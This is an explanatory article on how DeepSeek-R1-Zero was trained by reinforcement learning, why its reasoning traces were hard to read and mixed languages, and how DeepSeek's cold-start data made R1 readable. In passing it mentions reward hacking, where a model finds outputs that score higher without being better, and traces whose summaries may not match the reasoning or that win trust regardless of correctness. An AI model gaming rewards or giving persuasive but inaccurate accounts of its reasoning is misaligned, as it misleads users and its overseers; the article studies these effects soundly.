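# DeepSeek-R1-Zero's unreadable reasoning traces and how DeepSeek-R1 was made readable

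## How DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released in January 2025 alongside the better-known DeepSeek-R1. It wrote out long passages of reasoning before answering hard mathematics and programming problems, and its scores put it among the strongest reasoning models at the time. By DeepSeek's own account, the reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed Chinese with English. What the training rewarded helps explain why the model became so good at reasoning but wrote it down so badly.

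DeepSeek first described how it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It did so again in Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), which *Nature* published that September. Much of the practical detail is in the supplement to the *Nature* paper.

### The base model, and the stage DeepSeek left out

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers build the model in stages, and the first stage results in a base model, which can only continue text. Given an exam question, a base model may write the next question on the paper instead of an answer.

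R1-Zero's base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, including a good deal of mathematics and code. Before R1-Zero's training began, V3-Base already scored 61.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, with four worked examples in the prompt (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). DeepSeek acknowledged in the supplement that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned something from those models indirectly.

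The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people or other models write example answers and the model is trained to reproduce them token by token. DeepSeek trained its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, on 1.5 million such examples. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own outputs, some procedure gives each output a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Example answers specify everything about how a good answer looks, including its language, tone and layout, whereas a reward specifies these features only if the score measures them.

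By 2025 researchers knew that a model does better on hard problems if it first writes out intermediate steps, called a trace or chain of thought. A model will often write one if the prompt includes "Let's think step by step", and fine-tuning on good step-by-step solutions helps further. The obvious way to build a reasoning model was therefore to collect many such solutions and train a model to imitate them.

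DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Guo and colleagues gave two reasons. Solutions with human-written steps are slow to collect, and the team supposed that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored, while a model left alone might find better, less human ways to reason. They added in the supplement that human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model would learn most from.

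The success of R1-Zero supports only part of this hypothesis. The run showed that V3-Base did not need fine-tuning to become a strong reasoner, but it did not test whether fine-tuning on human traces would have held the model back. Testing that would take a second run from the same base model, fine-tuned on human traces first. The result also depended on the size of the base model. DeepSeek had earlier tried the same approach on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models repeated themselves as their outputs grew longer, and they made no meaningful gains on the mathematics contest that DeepSeek used for validation. Gains appeared with models of 32 billion parameters and up.

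Without SFT, DeepSeek-R1-Zero also missed the stage where a model usually learns to write for a reader.

### The template and the two rewards

A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek had to present each question as text whose natural continuation would be a worked answer. It used a fixed template, a few sentences long, that describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks through the problem before answering. The reasoning goes between "think" tags and the answer between "answer" tags. The question follows this description, then a cue for the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

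Guo and colleagues deliberately put nothing in the template about what the reasoning should contain, because they wanted to watch how the model's reasoning developed by itself. The template also doesn't name a language. The published template is in English, while the training questions were in both English and Chinese.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) independently tested V3-Base on 500 questions from MATH, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response attempted an answer or merely continued the text. Without a template, V3-Base answered less often than any other base model tested, but DeepSeek's template made it answer far more often. The template therefore had one effect that fine-tuning normally has, getting the model to answer at all, but not the others.

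The training then scored each output on accuracy and on format.

The accuracy reward came from automatic checks. For mathematics questions, the model had to put its final answer in a marked box, and a program gave a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek checked answers to programming problems with a compiler and a set of test cases. Science questions were multiple choice. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because no simple program could check whether a proof was correct. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and its strength is that the check is hard to fool.

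The format reward went to outputs that kept their reasoning inside the think tags. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight:

Reward = accuracy reward + format reward

Guo and colleagues explained the format reward as an aid to interpretation, since the tags mark off the thought process for anyone who wants to study it. But the reward depends only on the tags, so a page of fragments in two languages can earn it just as a page of clear English can.

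DeepSeek chose not to grade reasoning tasks with a neural reward model, a commonly used second network that learns to predict which outputs people prefer. Such a network might have scored muddled prose lower, but in DeepSeek's experience, a model in a long training run finds outputs that score higher without being any better, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek also tried grading traces step by step but gave up because it was hard to define a step and harder to judge whether one was correct. As a result, qualities that only a reader would notice in a trace had no effect on its score. Language is a partial exception because a program can count the words in each language, and DeepSeek added a rule of that kind when it built R1.

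Other researchers seem not to have found the omission odd at the time. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists projects that copied or extended the recipe, with rewards for accuracy alone or for accuracy and format. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a later recipe, drops the format reward on the grounds that it can hinder exploration.

### From rewards to changes in the model

DeepSeek used the rewards to update the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward an unfinished output will eventually earn. This takes a lot of compute and works poorly for long traces, in which the model may later reverse what it wrote earlier. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same question and scores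 each one against the rest of the group, so it does not need the second network.

For a group of n outputs with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of output i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes an output more probable in future, and a negative one makes it less probable.

If two of four outputs have the right answer and only accuracy is rewarded, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right output has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each wrong one has (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. If all four outputs also use the tags properly and each receives another 1 for it, the rewards become 2, 2, 1 and 1. The mean rises to 1.5, but the standard deviation and the advantages don't change. So once the model uses the tags every time, the format reward no longer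 affects the advantages, and outputs differ only in accuracy.

The same four outputs, with invented descriptions of their traces, look like this:

| Trace | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear English | Right | 2 | +1 |
| English and Chinese mixed, hard to follow | Right | 2 | +1 |
| Clear English | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| English and Chinese mixed, hard to follow | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

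The calculation doesn't use anything in the first column, so training makes the muddled trace with the right answer more likely and the clear trace with the wrong answer less likely.

Training also strengthens or weakens each trace as a whole. In the method *DeepSeekMath* describes, when the reward comes only at the end of an output, every token in that output gets the same advantage. A stray Chinese phrase in a successful trace is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the DeepSeek-R1 paper for *Nature*, told Science News that tangents on the way to a correct answer are rewarded too (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, 2025). He finds it strange to train on outcomes alone and then assume that the model has learned something about the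 process.

If muddled traces reach the right answer exactly as often as clear ones, the pushes in the table cancel out over many questions, and the reward makes the traces neither more nor less muddled. The formula therefore explains why training didn't correct the bad habits, but not where they came from or whether they helped.

If all the outputs for a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about accuracy from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds by luck, and Liu and colleagues confirmed that V3-Base did when they gave it eight tries at each question. The formula also gives rare successes a large weight. With one right output among sixteen, the right one has an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces whatever style the lucky trace happened to have. Liu and colleagues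 regard this extra weight on very hard and very easy questions as a bias in the method.

Besides the reward, GRPO's objective includes a limit on how far any one update can move the model and a small penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models distribute their probabilities over possible texts. It could have held R1-Zero close to the ordinary prose of its base model, but Guo and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. After each replacement, the penalty tied the model to its own recent style. They expected the model to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps and wanted to allow this. Others later removed the penalty. Liu and colleagues did so because its usual purpose is to keep a model within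 the range where a learned reward network is accurate, and a rule-based check is not limited to such a range.

### The run and its results

At each training step, DeepSeek took 32 questions and sampled 16 outputs for each, or 512 in all. The run lasted 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million outputs. Outputs were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit to 65,536. Both accuracy and average output length jumped at that point. The run used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek estimated cost $202,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour. That excludes the cost of training the base model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, so training the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken roughly 26 times as many chip-hours as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

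DeepSeek reported that the run made 1.6 passes through its questions, which implies about 208,000 distinct questions. But the supplement lists only 80,000 to 88,000 reasoning questions, depending on how one counts the bug-fixing tasks. The list may describe a different set from the one R1-Zero was trained on.

DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest whose answers are all numbers and so are easy to check. During training, the model's accuracy on single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled repeatedly and took the most common answer. Human contestants averaged about 38%. These results were striking in early 2025, especially for a model whose only examples of reasoning came from the web text used to train its base model.

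The first version of the preprint, from January 2025, gives R1-Zero's final score as 71.0%. The revised version gives 77.9%, as does the *Nature* paper. Commentary from the first half of 2025 generally uses the lower figure.

The traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over the run. Guo and colleagues interpreted this as the model learning to think for longer. They counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end. "Wait" was almost absent early on and rose sharply after step 8,000, around when the length limit doubled. In one trace they printed, the model stops in the middle of its algebra to write that it has had an "aha moment".

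Liu and colleagues found that V3-Base already wrote "Aha", "wait" and similar phrases before any reinforcement learning, so training amplified an existing habit. In R1-Zero's outputs, these phrases did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Liu and colleagues also argued that some of the growth in length came from the algorithm. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides each output's contribution by its length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers and so encourages them. The formula in the *Nature* paper omits that division, so it is hard to say how strongly this affected R1-Zero. If it had an effect, some of the text in these traces is padding that training encouraged by accident.

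The gains were also narrow. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its answer, the score fell from 58.6% for V3-Base to 46.6% for R1-Zero. The chat model DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base using 1.5 million examples to imitate, scored 86.1%.

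## What DeepSeek reported about the traces in January 2025

DeepSeek reported the flaws in R1-Zero's writing together with the model's scores. In the abstract of the January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, it praises the model's reasoning and then lists two problems, "poor readability, and language mixing". It repeats these in almost the same words in the introduction and at the end of the section on R1-Zero, where it says it built R1 partly to make the reasoning more readable.

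### What "poor readability" covered

When discussing the data used to start R1's training, the preprint says that R1-Zero's output was "often not suitable for reading". For example, a response might mix languages or lack the markdown formatting that would highlight the answer for a user. (Markdown is a set of plain-text marks that chat programs display as headings, bold type and lists.) In the supplement to the *Nature* paper that September, Guo and colleagues also reported that R1-Zero's closing section gave only the final answer, where a user would expect a short solution.

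Language mixing can make the trace itself hard to read, since a reader who knows only English can't follow the argument where it switches to Chinese. The formatting and the bare final answer mostly affect what comes after the trace, but they also make an unreadable trace a bigger problem. If the response ends with a number and no working, a reader who wants to know where it came from has to go through thousands of tokens of reasoning.

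R1-Zero's rewards explain its bare answers fairly well, since a boxed number received the same reward as a worked solution, and headings and bold type did not increase the reward.

The *DeepSeek-R1* model card, the page that accompanies the downloadable model, has nearly the same sentence as the preprint's abstract but lists "endless repetition" first. Unlike the other defects, endless repetition lowers the model's reward, because a trace that loops until it hits the length limit never reaches an answer and so gets no reward for accuracy. Training should have made such loops rarer, although a trace that repeats itself for a while and then recovers loses no reward.

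How often a model repeats itself also depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. DeepSeek found that long-reasoning models repeated themselves more when they always chose the most likely token. It ran its own benchmarks at a temperature of 0.6, and the model card recommends 0.5 to 0.7 to prevent endless repetition. People who run R1-Zero at different temperatures could therefore form different opinions of its writing.

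DeepSeek said little about what else made the traces hard to read. Guo and colleagues noted that R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I", which they said users find more engaging, but this is a matter of taste. DeepSeek also described the output of an intermediate checkpoint in R1's training as "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", and discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Layout was evidently part of the problem there, and it may have been in R1-Zero too.

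### The bilingual explanation

The January preprint does not explain why R1-Zero mixed languages. In the main text of the September *Nature* paper, Guo and colleagues attributed R1-Zero's poor readability and language mixing to a base model trained on several languages, "especially English and Chinese". They were less certain in the supplement, where they wrote that the mostly Chinese and English training data "might be the cause" of the mixing when no reward for consistent language is present.

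The supplement's wording fits the evidence better than the main text's. The main text also attributes too much to the bilingual base model, which has no obvious connection with missing headings or bare final answers.

The explanation is plausible, though partial, for language mixing. A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After a line of English, English words usually get almost all of the probability, but a model trained on mathematics in English and Chinese may give a small share to a Chinese continuation. Sampling will sometimes pick that continuation, which then becomes part of the text the model is continuing and makes more Chinese likely. R1-Zero's reward did not discourage switching languages.

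Longer traces give the model more chances to switch languages. As a hypothetical example, if the chance of switching is 1 in 10,000 at each token, a trace of 500 tokens has about a 5% chance of containing a switch, and a trace of 10,000 tokens has about a 63% chance. As R1-Zero's traces lengthened, mixed ones could have become much more common even if training didn't change the model's tendency to switch at each token.

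A bilingual base model and a reward that didn't depend on language are enough to allow mixing, but they don't show that training favoured it. It would have done so only if mixed traces reached the right answer more often than single-language traces on the same questions. That might have happened if, for instance, the model had learned some technique mainly from Chinese web pages and used it more reliably in Chinese. If switching languages made errors more likely, training would have discouraged mixing.

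DeepSeek could have tested this by comparing the accuracy of mixed and unmixed traces for each question. Measuring language mixing throughout training would also have helped, especially if adjusted for trace length. DeepSeek tracked words such as "wait" during training but published no equivalent data on language mixing.

Guo and colleagues came closest to claiming a benefit from mixing languages when they discussed a limitation of the finished R1. The model may reason in English even when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese. They suggested that this may be because it gets better results in those two, the main languages of its base model. If they are right, that explains why training would favor English over French, but it's harder to see why it would favor a mixture of English and Chinese over either one alone.

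Reinforcement learning may increase language mixing. DeepSeek reported that traces often mixed languages during R1's own reinforcement learning, particularly when prompts were in several languages, even though it had screened R1's starting data for mixed languages. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained without a language reward, and its traces drifted away from the target language as training continued. Neither case is a measurement of R1-Zero, because the smaller model was built on a different base and R1 had already learned from rewritten examples.

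### How little evidence DeepSeek published

DeepSeek gave no figure for how often R1-Zero mixed languages. When it prepared R1's starting data, it sampled several R1-Zero traces for each of thousands of prompts and used rules to detect repetition and mixed languages. It could have calculated a rate for those prompts by counting the traces that failed the language rule. Later work from outside DeepSeek, such as *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), counted language mixing in reasoning models systematically.

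DeepSeek also did not report a study in which people rated how easily they could follow the traces. Its annotators rewrote some of them, so its complaint that the traces were hard to read is presumably based on a good deal of reading, but other people would find it hard to check that impression.

The closest published comparison is AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another language model judges which of two responses to an everyday request is better. After an adjustment for length, R1-Zero won 24.7% of its comparisons and R1 won 87.6%. But DeepSeek showed the judge only the final summary, so the gap is not direct evidence about the traces. Some of the gap may also be because R1-Zero tends to give only a final answer. DeepSeek also cited votes by human users on Chatbot Arena, but only for R1.

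The best-known passage R1-Zero wrote is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek published in the preprint and again in *Nature*. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. R1-Zero squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and gets a fourth-degree equation. Then it stops and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It goes back to the original equation and squares both sides again.

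All the words in the excerpt are English, and the algebra before the interruption is correct. Anyone who remembers school algebra can follow it line by line. It is less clear what the insight was, because the printed text repeats steps the model had already taken and stops before reaching an answer.

The most famous sample of R1-Zero's reasoning is readable, but it is weak evidence against the complaint that the model's reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek chose the passage to illustrate the model rethinking its approach, shortened it with ellipses, and took it from an intermediate version of R1-Zero without saying which training step it came from. The excerpt probably doesn't come from the very beginning of the run, because it contains the word "wait", which was very rare early on. If the writing got worse towards the end, this passage wouldn't show it. The preprint includes no mixed-language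 trace for comparison.

In September, Guo and colleagues described the mixing more mildly in *Nature*, writing that R1-Zero was "occasionally combining English and Chinese" within a single trace. This doesn't necessarily contradict the preprint, where DeepSeek used "often" for output that was hard to read in general and wrote only that responses "may" mix languages. The two statements could both be accurate if poor layout and missing explanations were more common than mixing. But DeepSeek gave no rate, so "occasionally" could mean anything from one trace in five to one in five hundred.

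### What outside users saw

Other researchers soon repeated DeepSeek's description without adding independent evidence. For example, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an April 2025 study of R1, lists poor readability and language switching among R1-Zero's undesirable traits in its background section.

DeepSeek's reports were difficult to check because R1-Zero is far too large to run on an ordinary computer and, according to ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (January 29, 2025), hardly any providers were hosting it. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a reasoning benchmark, got access through two that were.

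ARC Prize tested R1-Zero on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. R1-Zero scored 14%, close to R1's 15.8%, but used about 11,000 tokens on average, compared with 6,000 for R1. ARC Prize reported "little to no evidence of incoherence" and concluded that a model can reason accurately and legibly without supervised fine-tuning when its answers are easy to verify.

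That is a strong conclusion to draw from one kind of puzzle. ARC Prize printed no traces and did not explain how it judged coherence. Coherence also doesn't rule out language mixing, since a trace that switches between English and Chinese may make sense to someone who reads both. ARC Prize noted that people online had corroborated DeepSeek's complaint. Even a coherent trace takes longer to check when it is nearly twice as long.

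Users on Hugging Face, the website where DeepSeek published the model, also disagreed about the reported problems. In a thread titled *readability and language mixing issues*, a user called unakar said they had tried "many samples" and found the output "quite normal", and asked whether anyone had evidence of the problems. Another user replied that they were seeing mixed languages.

Neither user posted a trace, a prompt or their settings, and it's unclear from the reply which version its author was running. Their accounts could both be accurate, because a model that mixes languages only some of the time will look normal to some users. The choice of questions may also matter. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that hard questions are more likely than easy ones to produce illegible traces, so someone who tries R1-Zero on a few simple problems could easily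 miss the fault.

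## How the cold-start data were made

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages and began working on readability in the first. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand reasoning traces that people and another model had rewritten. This was meant to make V3-Base's output readable before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek called these traces cold-start data, after the engineering term for starting a system that has nothing to work from.

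In the *Nature* paper, Guo and colleagues named the three checkpoints, or saved intermediate models, that came before the finished R1.

| Stage | Starting model | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V3-Base | Supervised fine-tuning on the cold-start data | Dev1 |
| 2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, with an added reward for staying in one language | Dev2 |
| 3 | V3-Base | Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | Dev3 |
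| 4 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning questions and general requests | R1 |

For stage 3, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base instead of continuing from Dev2. About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples were reasoning traces written by Dev2, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. R1 therefore got its style from the cold-start data indirectly. Dev1 learned to imitate the rewritten traces, Dev2 presumably kept much of their style as its reasoning improved, and a fresh copy of V3-Base then learned from Dev2's traces.

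Guo and colleagues put the computing cost of creating the fine-tuning data at 5,000 chip-hours, or about $10,000. Training R1 took another 41,000 chip-hours. The $10,000 covers the cold-start data and the 800,000 later examples, but not whatever DeepSeek paid the people who rewrote and checked traces.

### Choosing which traces to keep

In the January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek listed four ways it had tried to collect cold-start data. It gave a model a long trace as an example to follow, asked models directly for detailed answers with reflection and verification, gathered readable R1-Zero outputs, and had people clean up the results. It didn't say how much each method contributed. The supplement to the *Nature* paper describes the process in more detail, with R1-Zero supplying most of the raw material.

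The team collected thousands of varied reasoning questions and had R1-Zero attempt each one several times at a temperature of 1.0. That is higher than the 0.6 DeepSeek used for benchmarks, and it makes the attempts differ more from one another, which is useful if the failures can go in the bin. Suppose one attempt in five was both correct and tidy, and that attempts succeeded independently. A single attempt would yield a usable trace for 20% of the questions, and eight attempts would yield one for about 83%. (These figures are invented. DeepSeek did not publish its own.)

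DeepSeek kept only outputs with a correct final answer and a readable format. It checked mathematical answers with sympy, a Python library that does algebra with symbols. Sympy can work out that (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are equal, which a simple text comparison would miss. To check readability, DeepSeek used rules that detected repetition and mixed languages.

Such rules can catch a paragraph that appears five times or Chinese characters in an English argument, but not a skipped step or an undefined symbol, so a trace could pass and still be hard to read. The filter would also remove any question that R1-Zero could solve only with an unreadable trace. If harder questions produced messier writing, the set would lean towards easier ones.

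Programming questions needed a different check. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two websites that run programming contests. The sites don't publish the test cases they use to judge entries, so DeepSeek made its own. It had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write small programs that generate test inputs, including very large or awkward ones meant to make slow solutions run out of time. DeepSeek then used existing contest entries known to be correct to find and discard invalid tests. From the rest, it chose tests that revealed the flaws in entries known to be wrong.

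In both papers, DeepSeek gave the size of the cold-start set only as "thousands". It didn't say how many of the 7,655 programming problems had a usable trace, or whether these were in addition to the thousands of other questions. Either 3,000 or 10,000 examples would fit that description.

### Rewriting the traces

Human annotators rewrote some R1-Zero traces in what Guo and colleagues called "a more natural, human conversational style". DeepSeek then put the rewritten traces in a prompt as examples, and a language model rewrote many more traces in the same style. This technique, called few-shot prompting, lets a model pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters.

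The rewriting model was presumably DeepSeek-V3, since Guo and colleagues wrote in a nearby passage that V3 refined both the traces and the summaries. They quoted one of the instructions given to the model: "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question."

DeepSeek didn't explain why traces still needed translating after the mixed ones had been filtered out. The filter may have removed only the worst cases, or some traces may have been entirely in the wrong language. If R1-Zero answered an English question only in Chinese, the trace would pass a rule against mixing, but an English reader would still need a translation.

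After this editing, most of the wording in a cold-start trace came from V3 or an annotator, even where the mathematics was still R1-Zero's. This matters to anyone who reads R1's traces as a record of how the model reached its answers.

R1-Zero usually ended with only an answer, so DeepSeek also needed a summary for each trace. It published the full prompt for this step, which contains the question and the trace, with instructions to write a clear, well-formatted solution in the question's language. The solution must show the key steps, put the final answer in a box, and avoid colloquial language and phrases like "thought process". It must also stay consistent with the trace and add no new reasoning steps or conclusions. The model writing the solution must not try to solve the question itself.

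Without those last restrictions, the summary could easily have given a better solution than the one in the trace. R1 would then have learned from examples in which the explanation for the user doesn't match the reasoning before it. But a prompt can't guarantee that the summaries follow the restrictions, and DeepSeek did not report how often they didn't.

DeepSeek published no equivalent restriction for rewriting the traces. The supplement omits the instructions for that step, apart from the sentence about translation, so readers can't tell whether V3 was allowed to fill gaps, cut dead ends or correct mistakes without noting them. DeepSeek also didn't print an R1-Zero trace next to its rewritten version, which would have cleared up much of this.

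Every output from the rewriting model then went through a second round of human verification, for "quality and consistency". DeepSeek didn't say how many people took part, what they looked for or how much they rejected, so it's unclear how thorough the check was. Checking the mathematics line by line would have been a large project, since 5,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each would come to 25 million tokens, about as much text as 200 novels.

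### Easy sums, and the fine-tuning itself

For questions as simple as "1 + 1 = ?", DeepSeek had V3, rather than R1-Zero, write the entire response, using a prompt with two worked examples. In one example, which asks how much 5 + 4 is, the trace begins "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4", gives the sum, and ends without reflection or a second attempt. A short solution with a boxed 9 follows.

DeepSeek wanted these responses to be concise, presumably because a model trained to double-check its work will otherwise do so even when it doesn't need to. The examples solved this problem only partly at best. In the *Nature* paper, Guo and colleagues still listed overthinking on simple questions among R1's limitations.

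Every example consisted of a marker, the trace, another marker and the summary, in that order. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on them for two or three passes, with 128 examples per update and up to 32,768 tokens per example. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, started at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and fell gradually to a tenth of that.

The cold-start training was short. Three passes over 5,000 examples would take fewer than 120 updates, compared with 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, though the updates were larger because the initial learning rate was about 17 times R1-Zero's. Dev1 reasoned less well than R1-Zero, most clearly in mathematics, and Guo and colleagues blamed the small size of the cold-start set.

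### Why DeepSeek wanted cold-start data

DeepSeek gave different reasons in January and September for fine-tuning on cold-start data before reinforcement learning. In January, it wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that fine-tuning first would prevent an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning. It also listed two advantages, readability and "potential". By potential it meant that it had seen better performance than R1-Zero's after designing the data with "human priors", or people's assumptions about what good reasoning looks like. In the September supplement, Guo and colleagues called the motivation "primarily product-driven" and emphasized user experience.

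The January version describes the cold start partly as a training technique, while the September version describes it mostly as a decision about how a product should sound. These accounts don't contradict each other outright, because one set of data can serve several purposes.

DeepSeek's published evidence better supports the September version. V3-Base learned without cold-start data when it was trained into R1-Zero, so any early instability did not prevent learning. A cold start might still have made the run faster or safer, but DeepSeek published no comparison of runs with and without one.

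The claim of better performance is also hard to check. R1 had two further stages of training after Dev2, so its final scores are weak evidence of what the cold start did. Dev1 had the cold start but no reinforcement learning. Dev2 had both and is the closest match to R1-Zero, but it was also trained with the language reward.

Other researchers have found the training argument persuasive. *Reasoning Curriculum* begins training with a brief round of fine-tuning on worked mathematics, on the grounds that strong reasoning systems "almost always begin with some cold-start supervision". In its experiments, the fine-tuning helped the model imitate several reasoning skills, but reinforcement learning was still needed to turn them into higher scores. The fine-tuning is meant mainly to teach skills, and readability is secondary. V3-Base may have had less to gain from it, because it already wrote phrases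 like "wait".

The product motive makes sense because DeepSeek's app showed users R1's trace, which made the trace's prose part of the product. Earlier reasoning products had not shown users the trace. *DeepSeek is also a design story*, a January 2025 Platformer column, called the decision to show it "a surprise hit" and compared R1 to an assistant who explains how they understand a request and what they plan to do before starting work.

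### The voice DeepSeek chose

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek preferred traces that start with understanding the problem, followed by detailed reasoning that includes reflection and verification. They also wanted the traces to be in the first person throughout, which is why R1 writes "I".

For the general tasks in stage 3, DeepSeek also asked the model to keep its paragraphs short, use a conversational tone and leave markdown out of the trace. The model was told to start from the user's situation, including needs the user hadn't mentioned.

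The supplement includes three examples from the stage 3 data. In one, the model has to find the whole number n for which a minimum sum is also a whole number. The trace opens with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem" and soon adds "Hmm, okay, let me break this down." After some calculus, the model finds that the minimum sum equals √(n⁴ + 289). It then writes, "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". It lists the steps, accepts them, arrives at n = 12 and confirms that 12⁴ + 289 is the square of 145.

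The summary below the trace repeats the same argument in textbook prose, without the doubts or the "I". It still uses the "we" that DeepSeek replaced in the traces, as in the sentence that begins "First, we recognize that each term". R1 thus learned to work through problems in a chatty style and present its answers in a formal one.

The cold-start data limit what one can infer from R1's style. R1-Zero's training did not specify that a trace should contain reflection, so the growth in words like "wait" is evidence of what reinforcement learning does to V3-Base. R1, however, first learned from examples that people had chosen and edited partly because they contained reflection. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and are not a sign that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

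However, the checking in R1's traces is more than a stylistic habit. Like Dev2 before it, R1 went through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, which would have tended to weaken habits that led to wrong answers. But a "hmm" takes only one or two tokens and probably has little effect on the answer, so it could easily persist whether or not it is useful.

Guo and colleagues cited no study to show that users prefer this style. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) describes four user studies, each with a different kind of trace. Participants rated R1's raw traces lowest on every measure of interpretability, below summaries of the same traces and explanations written afterwards. They also reported more mental effort and frustration with R1's traces. A friendly tone evidently isn't enough to make a long trace easy to follow, but R1 could still be a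 large improvement on R1-Zero, which the studies did not include.

### Unwarranted trust

Guo and colleagues gave two caveats about the cold-start data, one of which is that the first-person style may "elicit unwarranted trust from users". DeepSeek wrote this caveat for the September publication, and peer review may have influenced it. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions of the model in response to reviewers' comments.

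Kambhampati, one of those reviewers, told Science News that lay people may assume a model that gets the right answer must have followed the right process. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) later tested how traces affect people's judgement. They gave high-school graduates eight problems each from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging which answers to believe. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw R1's full trace or some other explanation, with 25 people in each group.

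| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The traces made people more willing to accept right answers, but people who saw a trace accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw the answer alone. Palod and colleagues concluded that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, though their figures are somewhat more favorable to R1 than that. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

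Another of their results is closer to DeepSeek's worry. When participants said a trace had helped them understand how the AI got its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. Traces that read well may make people too ready to accept an answer, but people may also call a trace helpful because it has already convinced them. The comparison can't show which came first.

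*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes a larger, preregistered experiment with 752 people and edited reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants decided which job candidates to hire, with advice from the AI. In the second half, they also saw a rating of each candidate's personality, which they knew the AI didn't have. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when its reasoning was hidden and 81.7% when they saw a long version. A short version raised agreement almost as much. The personality rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 points without the reasoning and by 15.0 points with it.

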